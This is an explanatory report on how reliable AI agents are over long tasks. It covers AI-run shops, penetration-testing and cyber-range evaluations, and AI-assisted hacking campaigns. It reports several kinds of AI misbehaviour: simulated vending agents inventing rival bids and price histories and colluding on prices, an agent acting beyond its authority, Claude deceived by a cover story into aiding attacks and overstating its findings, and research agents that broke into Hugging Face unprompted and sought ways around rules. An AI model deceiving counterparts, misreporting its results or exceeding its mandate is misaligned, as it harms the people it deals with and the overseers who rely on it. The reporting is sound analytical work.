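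Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused orders for harmful goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without looking up what they cost. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented, and it once promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods. After one of them pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when 99 percent of its customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, then brought them back within days.

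For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of each item's cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a rule requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, so better models account for only part of the improvement.

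Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as manager. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. It approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, which supports the worry that copies of one model are poor at checking each other. Neither agent needed sleep, and staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

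People could still talk the improved agents into bad deals. Both agents were ready to fix a price for January onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius, which had no authority to employ anyone, tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Futurism reports that in a separate trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

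Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of these problems, because the agents behaved like a friend who wants to be nice. Barak and Edelman doubted that superior intelligence would help an AI much in manipulating people, and compared the task to persuading a dog to give up a bone. At Anthropic, people manipulated the agents, partly because they could try one story after another until something worked.

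### A shop with an AI chief executive

Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) that the office machine grew into AI-run shops and cafes within a year. One of them, Andon Market in San Francisco, comes close to the all-AI firm in Barak and Edelman's thought experiment, except that people do the physical work. An agent named Luna has run the shop since April 2026. It chooses the goods, sets the prices and plans three human employees' shifts. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and told it to build a profitable business.

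According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the shop had taken in about $20,000 after five months, roughly what Andon Labs owed Anthropic for the use of its model, and just over $60,000 of the budget remained. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* put the loss at $62,000 after four months, so one of the two articles may give the money lost as the money left, or the reverse.

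By either figure, Luna was far from making a profit, but that would have been hard for anyone running the shop. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month was $37,500, nearly twice the shop's income. Andon Labs also has no matching shop with a human manager and AI advisers to compare it with, so nobody can say how much of the loss was due to Luna.

Some of the mistakes were certainly Luna's own. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It posted an employee's salary in a public channel and approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. One employee told the New York Times that she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. Backlund says Luna can do each of a shopkeeper's tasks separately but may lack some strategic element. That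 fits Barak and Edelman's prediction, although forgetting its own decisions is a more basic fault than poor strategy.

Luna was also lenient. It answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder first.

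Petersson welcomes this kindness towards employees but says that more ruthless models made more money in tests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5, running the simulated vending business, invented bids from rival suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that when three models ran competing machines, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. GPT-6 Sol, second only to Astra in earnings, kept goods it had not paid for. Opus 5.5 also deceived its suppliers, by making up price histories, but earned much less, so dishonesty alone doesn't explain the profits.

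Luna also runs on a Claude model, so models from the same developer have been too soft with real employees and dishonest with simulated suppliers. The difference may come from the setting, since Luna's employees ask for favours in one-to-one messages, while the simulated suppliers are obstacles to a higher score. So a model that is gentle with its staff might treat an opponent quite differently.

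## Network attacks in tests: endurance and error in people and agents

Breaking into a computer network takes hours of patient searching, and one misread result can waste many of them. The work should suit a machine that never tires, as long as it doesn't make too many mistakes. Companies hire penetration testers to attempt break-ins and report the weaknesses they find, so researchers can compare AI agents with skilled professionals, which they couldn't do in the vending-machine experiments.

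### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had people and AI agents search the same live network for weaknesses. The network had about 8,000 machines and belonged to a university's computer science department, which had agreed to the test. Ten professionals each received $2,000 to work for at least ten hours. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. Each genuine weakness earned points, with more for those that were serious or technically demanding.

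One version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2 points, behind the best human at 111.4 and ahead of the next best at 90.0. It combined models from three companies and submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid. At $59 an hour, it cost about as much as a professional. Another version, which used only OpenAI's GPT-5, cost $18 an hour and came seventh, with six valid findings out of 11.

The agent's endurance came from the software around the models. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other instances and keeps notes and a to-do list. When it has nothing left to try, the software summarises its progress, clears its memory and starts a new session from the summary. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which also ran GPT-5 but lacked this software, stopped in under 20 minutes and outscored only two of the ten people. Two other agents refused the task, although their underlying models did not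 refuse it inside ARTEMIS.

Working in parallel gave ARTEMIS a clear advantage. Whenever a scan turned up something interesting, it started another instance to investigate while the search went on. It ran about three of these at once on average and eight at its peak. Human testers had to remember to return to what they found, and one of the strongest noted a vulnerable server early on but never went back to it, though others reported it. Sleep had little to do with the result, because the professionals could spread their ten hours over four days.

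ARTEMIS was worse than the professionals at telling real weaknesses from apparent ones. The researchers rejected 7 of the 22 findings from its two versions as false or duplicate, but only 2 of the professionals' 71. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the site had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. Every false alarm wastes a client's time, but a real attacker may only need to try again, unless the false alarm alerts the defenders.

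Eight of the ten people found a critical weakness in a tool with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled with the interface, reported some minor faults in the same tool and moved on. But working through a command line helped it elsewhere. Modern browsers would not open one old server, so the people gave up on it, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in. The researchers later gave the cheaper version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. It seems to have had the skill to use these weaknesses but not the judgement to recognise where to look.

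Together, the ten people found 49 different weaknesses. Most of these were each found by only one or two people, so a client who hired all ten would have learned far more than from a single run of ARTEMIS. Nobody knows whether ten runs would have found a similar variety of weaknesses or mostly the same nine again.

The comparison also left out much of what makes a real attack hard. The university's staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, longer than this one. Ten people are also too few for firm statistics, and the agents ran on models from 2025 that are now well behind the best.

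### People with AI help

AI agents can be compared with people who use AI as well as with professionals. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, looked at people who had AI to help them. An earlier RAND experiment gave novices and technically trained people chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to solve a set of hacking puzzles. The participants almost never solved the harder puzzles, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference.

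The researchers then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved every puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person started it with simple instructions and stepped in when a process got stuck.

The agent used newer models than the people did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting a model act on its own. But people can use agents too, and an unskilled person with an agent might now do what trained people with chatbots couldn't do a year earlier. So the progress that makes agents more dangerous on their own also makes human attackers more dangerous.

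### An attack in 32 steps

Puzzles test one skill at a time, and agents could already solve the easy ones in early 2025. At a contest that April, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as 403 human teams, according to the organiser's account in Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). People did far better on the last challenges, which took several steps. The International AI Safety Report 2026 still described long attacks as beyond AI systems working alone. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, the report described systems that issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the situation and could not recover from simple errors.

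In The Last Ones, a simulation built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an attacker who already has access to a company network must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

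AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do. There is no human success rate to compare with these figures, because the 20 hours is AISI's estimate of how long the attack would take, not a record of people doing it.

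Small gains in accuracy have large effects on a long chain of steps. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that success at one doesn't affect the next. If p is the per-step reliability, meaning the chance of getting a single step right, the chance of finishing is p³²:

p³² = 0.30 gives p ≈ 0.963

p³² = 0.60 gives p ≈ 0.984

Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7 percent to 1.6 percent doubles the share of attacks completed. Completing 90 percent of attacks would require a failure rate of about 0.3 percent per step.

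AISI's average of 22 steps allows a rough check on the assumption. With a reliability of 96.3 percent, an attempt should complete about 18 steps on average. The seven failed attempts should have averaged about 12 steps but averaged nearly 18, which suggests that some of the later steps were much harder than the rest. Improving at one or two of those could have raised the completion rate without any general gain in accuracy.

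An agent can also be reliable at a step despite making mistakes, because it can retry the step until its budget runs out. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and results were still improving at that limit, so some failed attempts may only have needed a larger budget. Ten attempts per version is also a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would get six or more of those nine successes by chance about 18 percent of the time.

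The Last Ones had no defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder simulation with stronger protection and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026, AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

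The five hours in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives its median as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429 and lasted 42.6 hours without a break, longer than a standard working week, yet the model reached its goal every time. In 2025, by contrast, models running a simulated vending machine fell into loops from which they never recovered.

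Twelve successes in a row don't prove perfect reliability. A model with a 78 percent success rate would succeed 12 times in a row in about one series out of 20. But even a 78 percent success rate on a harder test would be well above Mythos Preview's rate on The Last Ones in May.

AISI had turned off the models' safeguards for the test. The network had automatic protection, but nobody was watching it, and AISI had to disable one of Windows' defences for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

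AISI, on the other hand, calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both statements can be true, because a bigger budget or better software might make the models more skilled at attacking than the test showed, while their ability to hide from people remains unmeasured. Real intrusions, such as the espionage campaign of 2025 and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, offer more evidence about that ability.

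### Time horizons and the half-life of an agent

Researchers often summarise how well an agent handles longer tasks in a single number, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calculates it. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length. The 50 percent and 80 percent horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those chances of success. A four-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a human expert four hours, though the agent may finish them in minutes.

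The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that a task contains. Its success rate then decays as a radioactive substance does. If T is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

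S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work therefore has one chance in four of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon:

t = T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × T

By the same formula, the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth of the 50 percent horizon. An agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes.

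The model fitted early results fairly well, though the measured ratios fell below its prediction of 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that supplied his data, found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, which gives ratios of 0.17 to 0.25.

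A constant failure rate fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. On METR's original tasks, the model had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant failure rate would have given it an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes. It failed one in five tasks that take a person 27 minutes, but completed half of those that take more than ten times as long.

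One possible explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. An agent that has understood the problem and set up its tools may already be past the worst. By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had given up the constant rate for this reason, after another researcher fitted the data with a curve that has one more parameter:

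S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. The ratio of the two horizons becomes 0.32^(1/k). Most agents had a k of about 0.6, which gives a ratio of 0.15, and people had a k of about 0.37, which gives 0.05. A ratio of 0.09 would need a k of about 0.48, between the values for people and most agents, but the fit gave Opus 4.5 a k similar to the other agents'. Ord was puzzled by this and suspected there was too little data on any single model.

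The same numbers can arise even if the failure rate stays constant during a task. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within each task, with a half-life of ten hours on the 70 percent of tasks that are easy and 20 minutes on the 30 percent that are hard. It would complete 80 percent of 27-minute tasks and 50 percent of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, as METR measured for Opus 4.5. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures. Among longer tasks, nearly all the successes come from easy ones, so the overall curve flattens.

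In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that this problem is general. With the type of curve METR uses, an 80 percent horizon below a quarter of the 50 percent horizon is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't show which of these occurs.

Running the same task more than once helps show whether an agent fails by chance or because it can't do that task. If an agent succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks and each attempt is a coin toss, two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it can always do half of the tasks and never the others, both will succeed half of the time. Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found signs that, for five leading models on the original tasks, the failure rate doesn't fall during a task and may rise. The result depends on assumptions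 that can't be tested with the data, and on METR's newer task set it changes with how METR obtained the human times. It therefore gives some reason to doubt that the failure rate falls, but doesn't prove that it rises.

Zhao also cites a finding that matters more for judging the threat. When METR ran an agent on the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. If attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60 percent. Zero Energy shows an extreme form of this pattern, in which two models never failed and one never succeeded.

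Running many copies of a model helps an attacker more if the model's failures are random. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of success, ten attempts give a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so an attacker who can keep trying can use a model that would be too unreliable for a single attempt. But if the model lacks a necessary skill, a thousand more copies will fail in the same place. The mixed results on The Last Ones suggest that repetition would have helped Mythos Preview there, as long as nobody noticed the failed attempts.

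These tests are also running out of long enough tasks. The longest in AISI's set of separate hacking tasks takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. By May 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If its 60 percent success rate on The Last Ones reflected a constant failure rate per hour of expert work, it should have solved 8-hour tasks only about 82 percent of the time and 12-hour tasks about 74 percent. A self-contained puzzle may be easier for an agent than a chain of steps across many machines that takes a person equally long.

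### Incoherent failures

Agents can fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different and senseless each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which is more common. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the errors into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has bias, and one that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow has variance. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

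Across all the tasks and leading models the researchers tested, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size differed between experiments, so they doubt that making models larger will alone remove the problem.

This fits some of the vending-machine failures, such as the model that typed out the names of its tools instead of using them. It seems harder to reconcile with the unanimous results in METR's data, but METR ranks tasks by how long a person needs, while Hägele and colleagues look at how long the model itself spends and how its errors vary. METR also records only success or failure, so two runs recorded as failures may have failed in quite different ways.

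Incoherence would handicap a hostile AI with a long plan, since one senseless action could expose the plan. But the measure describes what a model's failures are like, not how often they occur. A model that fails once in a thousand attempts, and differently each time, would score as highly incoherent and still be a formidable attacker. Incoherent actions can also do damage without any plan.

### Tired people

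People also make mistakes on long tasks, but in METR's data their success rate falls more slowly than that of agents. Ord notes that people completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of those lasting 12 hours. He writes that a constant failure rate would predict 6.25 percent at 12 hours, but his own rule that doubling a task's length squares the success rate gives 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 percent, which makes the gap between the prediction and people's actual success rate larger. People may be better at noticing and repairing their earlier mistakes. But the curve also mixes people of different ability, and that alone would flatten it, just as mixing easy and hard tasks does for agents.

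Comparisons between agents and people depend heavily on how hard the people tried. A forum post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, defines an agent's horizon as the task length at which its success rate drops to that of people. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks, the horizon for Opus 4.5 falls to 35.9 minutes.

Sleep loss measurably reduces accuracy. *Effects of stimulant drugs on actual and simulated driving* reviews experiments on real roads and in simulators in which people drove after a night without sleep. Their cars weaved 4.2 centimetres more within the lane than before, about the same increase as with 0.8 milligrams of alcohol per millilitre of blood. Scotland's legal limit for drivers is 0.5, which Lowrie and Brownlow (2020) used as the benchmark for their study of people awake for 24 hours, *The impact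 of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*. Many of the reviewed road tests had to stop early because the drivers were too tired to go on.

Staying in lane is monotonous, and a hacker absorbed in a puzzle may hold out better, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, a person would have to work through one night and most of a second to match GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. People can stay awake far longer, but not in good condition. *Does our sleep debt affect patients' safety?*, a medical review, describes Randy Gardner, who stayed awake for 264 hours and had serious problems with concentration, motivation and perception. He recovered after a few nights' sleep. Rest would not help an agent that misreads a login page, because it would start every new session with the same weakness.

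A human attacker has little reason to stay up if nobody is trying to stop the attack. The 20 hours of work in The Last Ones would take one person two and a half ordinary working days, and three people working in shifts could finish within a day. Not needing sleep matters more when defenders react. If a company's security staff leave at six in the evening and return at eight in the morning, an agent that gets in as they leave has 14 hours, almost enough for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. A company can remove that advantage by paying a night shift, though the staff would then have to recognise the attack and respond faster than the agent moves. Haigh advises British organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days.

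## The 2025 espionage campaign: human attackers using an AI

Network tests are done with the owners' consent, but in mid-September 2025 Anthropic found people using Claude to attack organisations without it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts and warning the targets.

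Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimates in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI.

### Who did what

The group built a program around Claude Code. An operator entered a target and clicked a button. The program then divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to several instances of Claude. It kept track of the results and used them to set the next jobs.

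People stepped back in to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems, and the final choice of data to take. In its shorter announcement of the case, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign and that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

The full report gives times for two tasks. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours searching a database and sorting what it found, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. If the shortest times are paired with each other, and the longest with each other, people contributed about 3 to 5 percent of the combined hours, well below the 10 to 20 percent of the overall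 effort that Anthropic attributes to them.

The size of the human share depends a good deal on what one counts. Anthropic's estimate, based on the pace, number and pattern of requests, covers only "tactical" work. It leaves out building the program, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and the part that took the most human work. Counting hours or requests also makes choosing a target look like a few seconds' work, although there would have been no attack without that choice.

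Besides the targets and the program, the operators supplied money, servers and a false story. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so they claimed to work for security firms and told Claude it was helping to test defences. Splitting the attack into small jobs made the story easier to believe, because checking whether a password works is a normal part of a security test. People fall for cover stories too, but a hired tester who spent days on the whole job would have had more chances to notice that something was wrong. Claude's training was a restraint, but it depended on information that the attackers controlled.

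### Speed, office hours and false findings

At the peak of the campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. It worked on many targets in parallel and kept separate records for each, so an attack could resume days later without anyone reconstructing what had happened. A human team can also divide targets among its members, but they have to brief each other and remember what they found.

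Claude's ability to work without sleep seems to have added little to the campaign. According to Klein, the usage logs showed that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. On that schedule, Claude was active for 45 of the 168 hours in a week and idle for almost three-quarters of the time. Anthropic treated these hours as a minor clue to the attackers' location. They also suggest that an AI that doesn't need sleep will still be limited to office hours if it has to wait for people to approve its next step.

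Claude's errors were one reason people had to stay involved. It often overstated its findings, and it sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. So the attackers had to check its results, as they would have had to with ARTEMIS. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the time Claude saved was spent checking its work.

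Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. A program can test a password by trying it. It is harder to recognise that a supposedly secret document has been on a public website for years, and a spy agency that misses this may take worthless material seriously.

The group also depended on Anthropic's service. When its sustained activity eventually set off the company's monitoring, Anthropic could shut the group out. Ten human hackers working without AI could not have been cut off this way. But Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to some networks to other teams, so closing the accounts may not have ended every intrusion.

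### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Many security researchers were unconvinced by Anthropic's report. They complained mainly that the company published no indicators of compromise (traces such as server addresses or file fingerprints that other defenders can look for in their own networks). Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could already detect them. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the report "marketing guff", and says that Anthropic did not answer the site's requests for technical information.

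Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with which it has agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. This partly answers the charge that defenders learned nothing useful. Everyone else must still rely on the word of a company that sells the model and recommends it for cyber defence.

Anthropic's 90 percent figure is Claude's share of the work, not how often it obeyed or succeeded. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group misreads it in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), where he asks why models give attackers what they want 90 percent of the time when other users get flattery and refusals. His broader doubt, that attackers could get so much more out of a model than anyone else, is harder to dismiss. The program around the model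 may explain part of the difference, since GPT-5 did better inside ARTEMIS than inside an ordinary coding agent. GTG-1002 had also put most of its human effort into the program around Claude.

Ars Technica also questions how useful the automation was, given that so few attacks succeeded, and whether hackers using traditional methods would have done better. Nobody can tell whether they would have, because there was no comparable human campaign against the same targets.

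Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were. This seems the most damaging criticism, because without those details they can't check the figure of 80 to 90 percent.

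Anthropic also corrected its claim about speed a day after the announcement, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". No person can type that fast, so even the corrected rate suggests automation. But a simple script can send several requests a second, so the rate alone is weak evidence of how much judgement Claude exercised.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and suggested they wanted Washington to notice. The hackers may also just have wanted the most capable model they could get.

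These critics cast doubt on how new and autonomous the campaign was, but none showed that it didn't happen. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls it "AI-assisted, partially autonomous". That fits the published evidence better than Anthropic's phrase, "without substantial human intervention".

### Has the human share shrunk?

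Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. By then criminals, lone activists and other states' spies had all adopted GTG-1002's way of working. The hardest human task in 2025 had been building the group's software, which took skilled people. Some of the later attackers instead downloaded free programs such as PentAGI, which do much of the same work.

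People also spent less time at the keyboard. One group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had agents search security products for unknown flaws, even while the operators were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. The AI's endurance mattered more in these operations than it had in 2025, because it had to wait for people less often.

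Attackers also found ways to reduce what they spent on computing and how much they had to check the AI's results themselves. A French-speaking activist, working alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 target organisations while using Claude with stolen access keys, so the keys' owners paid for the computing. Another group's workflow retested each reported way in and kept only those that worked, which would catch an invented password.

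Anthropic notes that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, and that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Autonomy made attacks cheaper and more numerous, but it didn't determine how much damage each one did.

Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises a broader Anthropic study of 832 accounts. In that study, 67.3 percent of the accounts used AI to write malicious software, and only 6.5 percent used it to help them move around inside a network they had broken into. The firm notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, which more sophisticated attackers may avoid.

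Evidence from outside Anthropic came in the autumn of 2026. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story, describes a hacker whose activity Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge observed. The hacker's instructions to the agents ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Within a few weeks, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and had breached those of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, which adds up to some 2,300 hours of agent work, more than a full-time employee works in a year.

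Only about 8 percent of the attempts succeeded, but Fagerland estimated that the whole campaign cost roughly $5,000, or about $4 per attempt. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* cautions that this figure is unconfirmed. Even a cost several times higher would largely answer Ars Technica's question about the usefulness of automation that usually fails. The damage is less clear. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, and one victim said its site held only product support information.

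In November, Google's analysts reported what they believe is the first attack with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that when a software maker released a security update, the hackers' system compared the old code with the new to infer which flaw the update fixed. It then wrote code to exploit that flaw and ran it automatically. People had still built the system and given it access to language models. The victims were mostly French media, entertainment and education websites, which suggests that someone had chosen them. Google also found that such tools are faster but less stealthy, and leave obvious traces.

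Attackers also need less skill than before. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports an FBI warning that ARTEX, another free program, lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. In the same month, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure, but failed attacks are easier to miss, so this isn't a reliable success rate.

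All this evidence probably leaves out the most careful attackers. Fagerland found his hacker by searching the web for attack software that people had left exposed. According to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, Google's evidence also came from an exposed server. GTG-1002 used a model whose maker was monitoring its use.

GTG-1002 was a stronger adversary than its people or its model would have been alone. Klein estimated that the work would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. Claude relied on the people to choose its targets and catch its false findings, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it would have attacked anyone on its own initiative. By late 2026 attackers could hand far more of the labour, and even some of the checking, to AI. The wish to spy or steal still came from a person in those attacks, but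 not when agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

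## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: agents acting without human direction

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people publish AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own AI agents, running in an internal security test. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI linked them to the break-in only a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

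Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They could study the agents' reasons as well as their actions because these models write out their reasoning as they work, called a chain of thought.

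### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent a program with a particular weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. So OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, but only the programs it assigned to them.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken in the intended way. OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

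The agents rarely gave up on an impossible task, whereas a person would eventually tire and stop. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. Some agents had large enough computing budgets to run for days. The longer OpenAI let agents reason, the more likely they were to look for a way around the rules. Their endurance therefore helped to cause the attack and also made it more effective.

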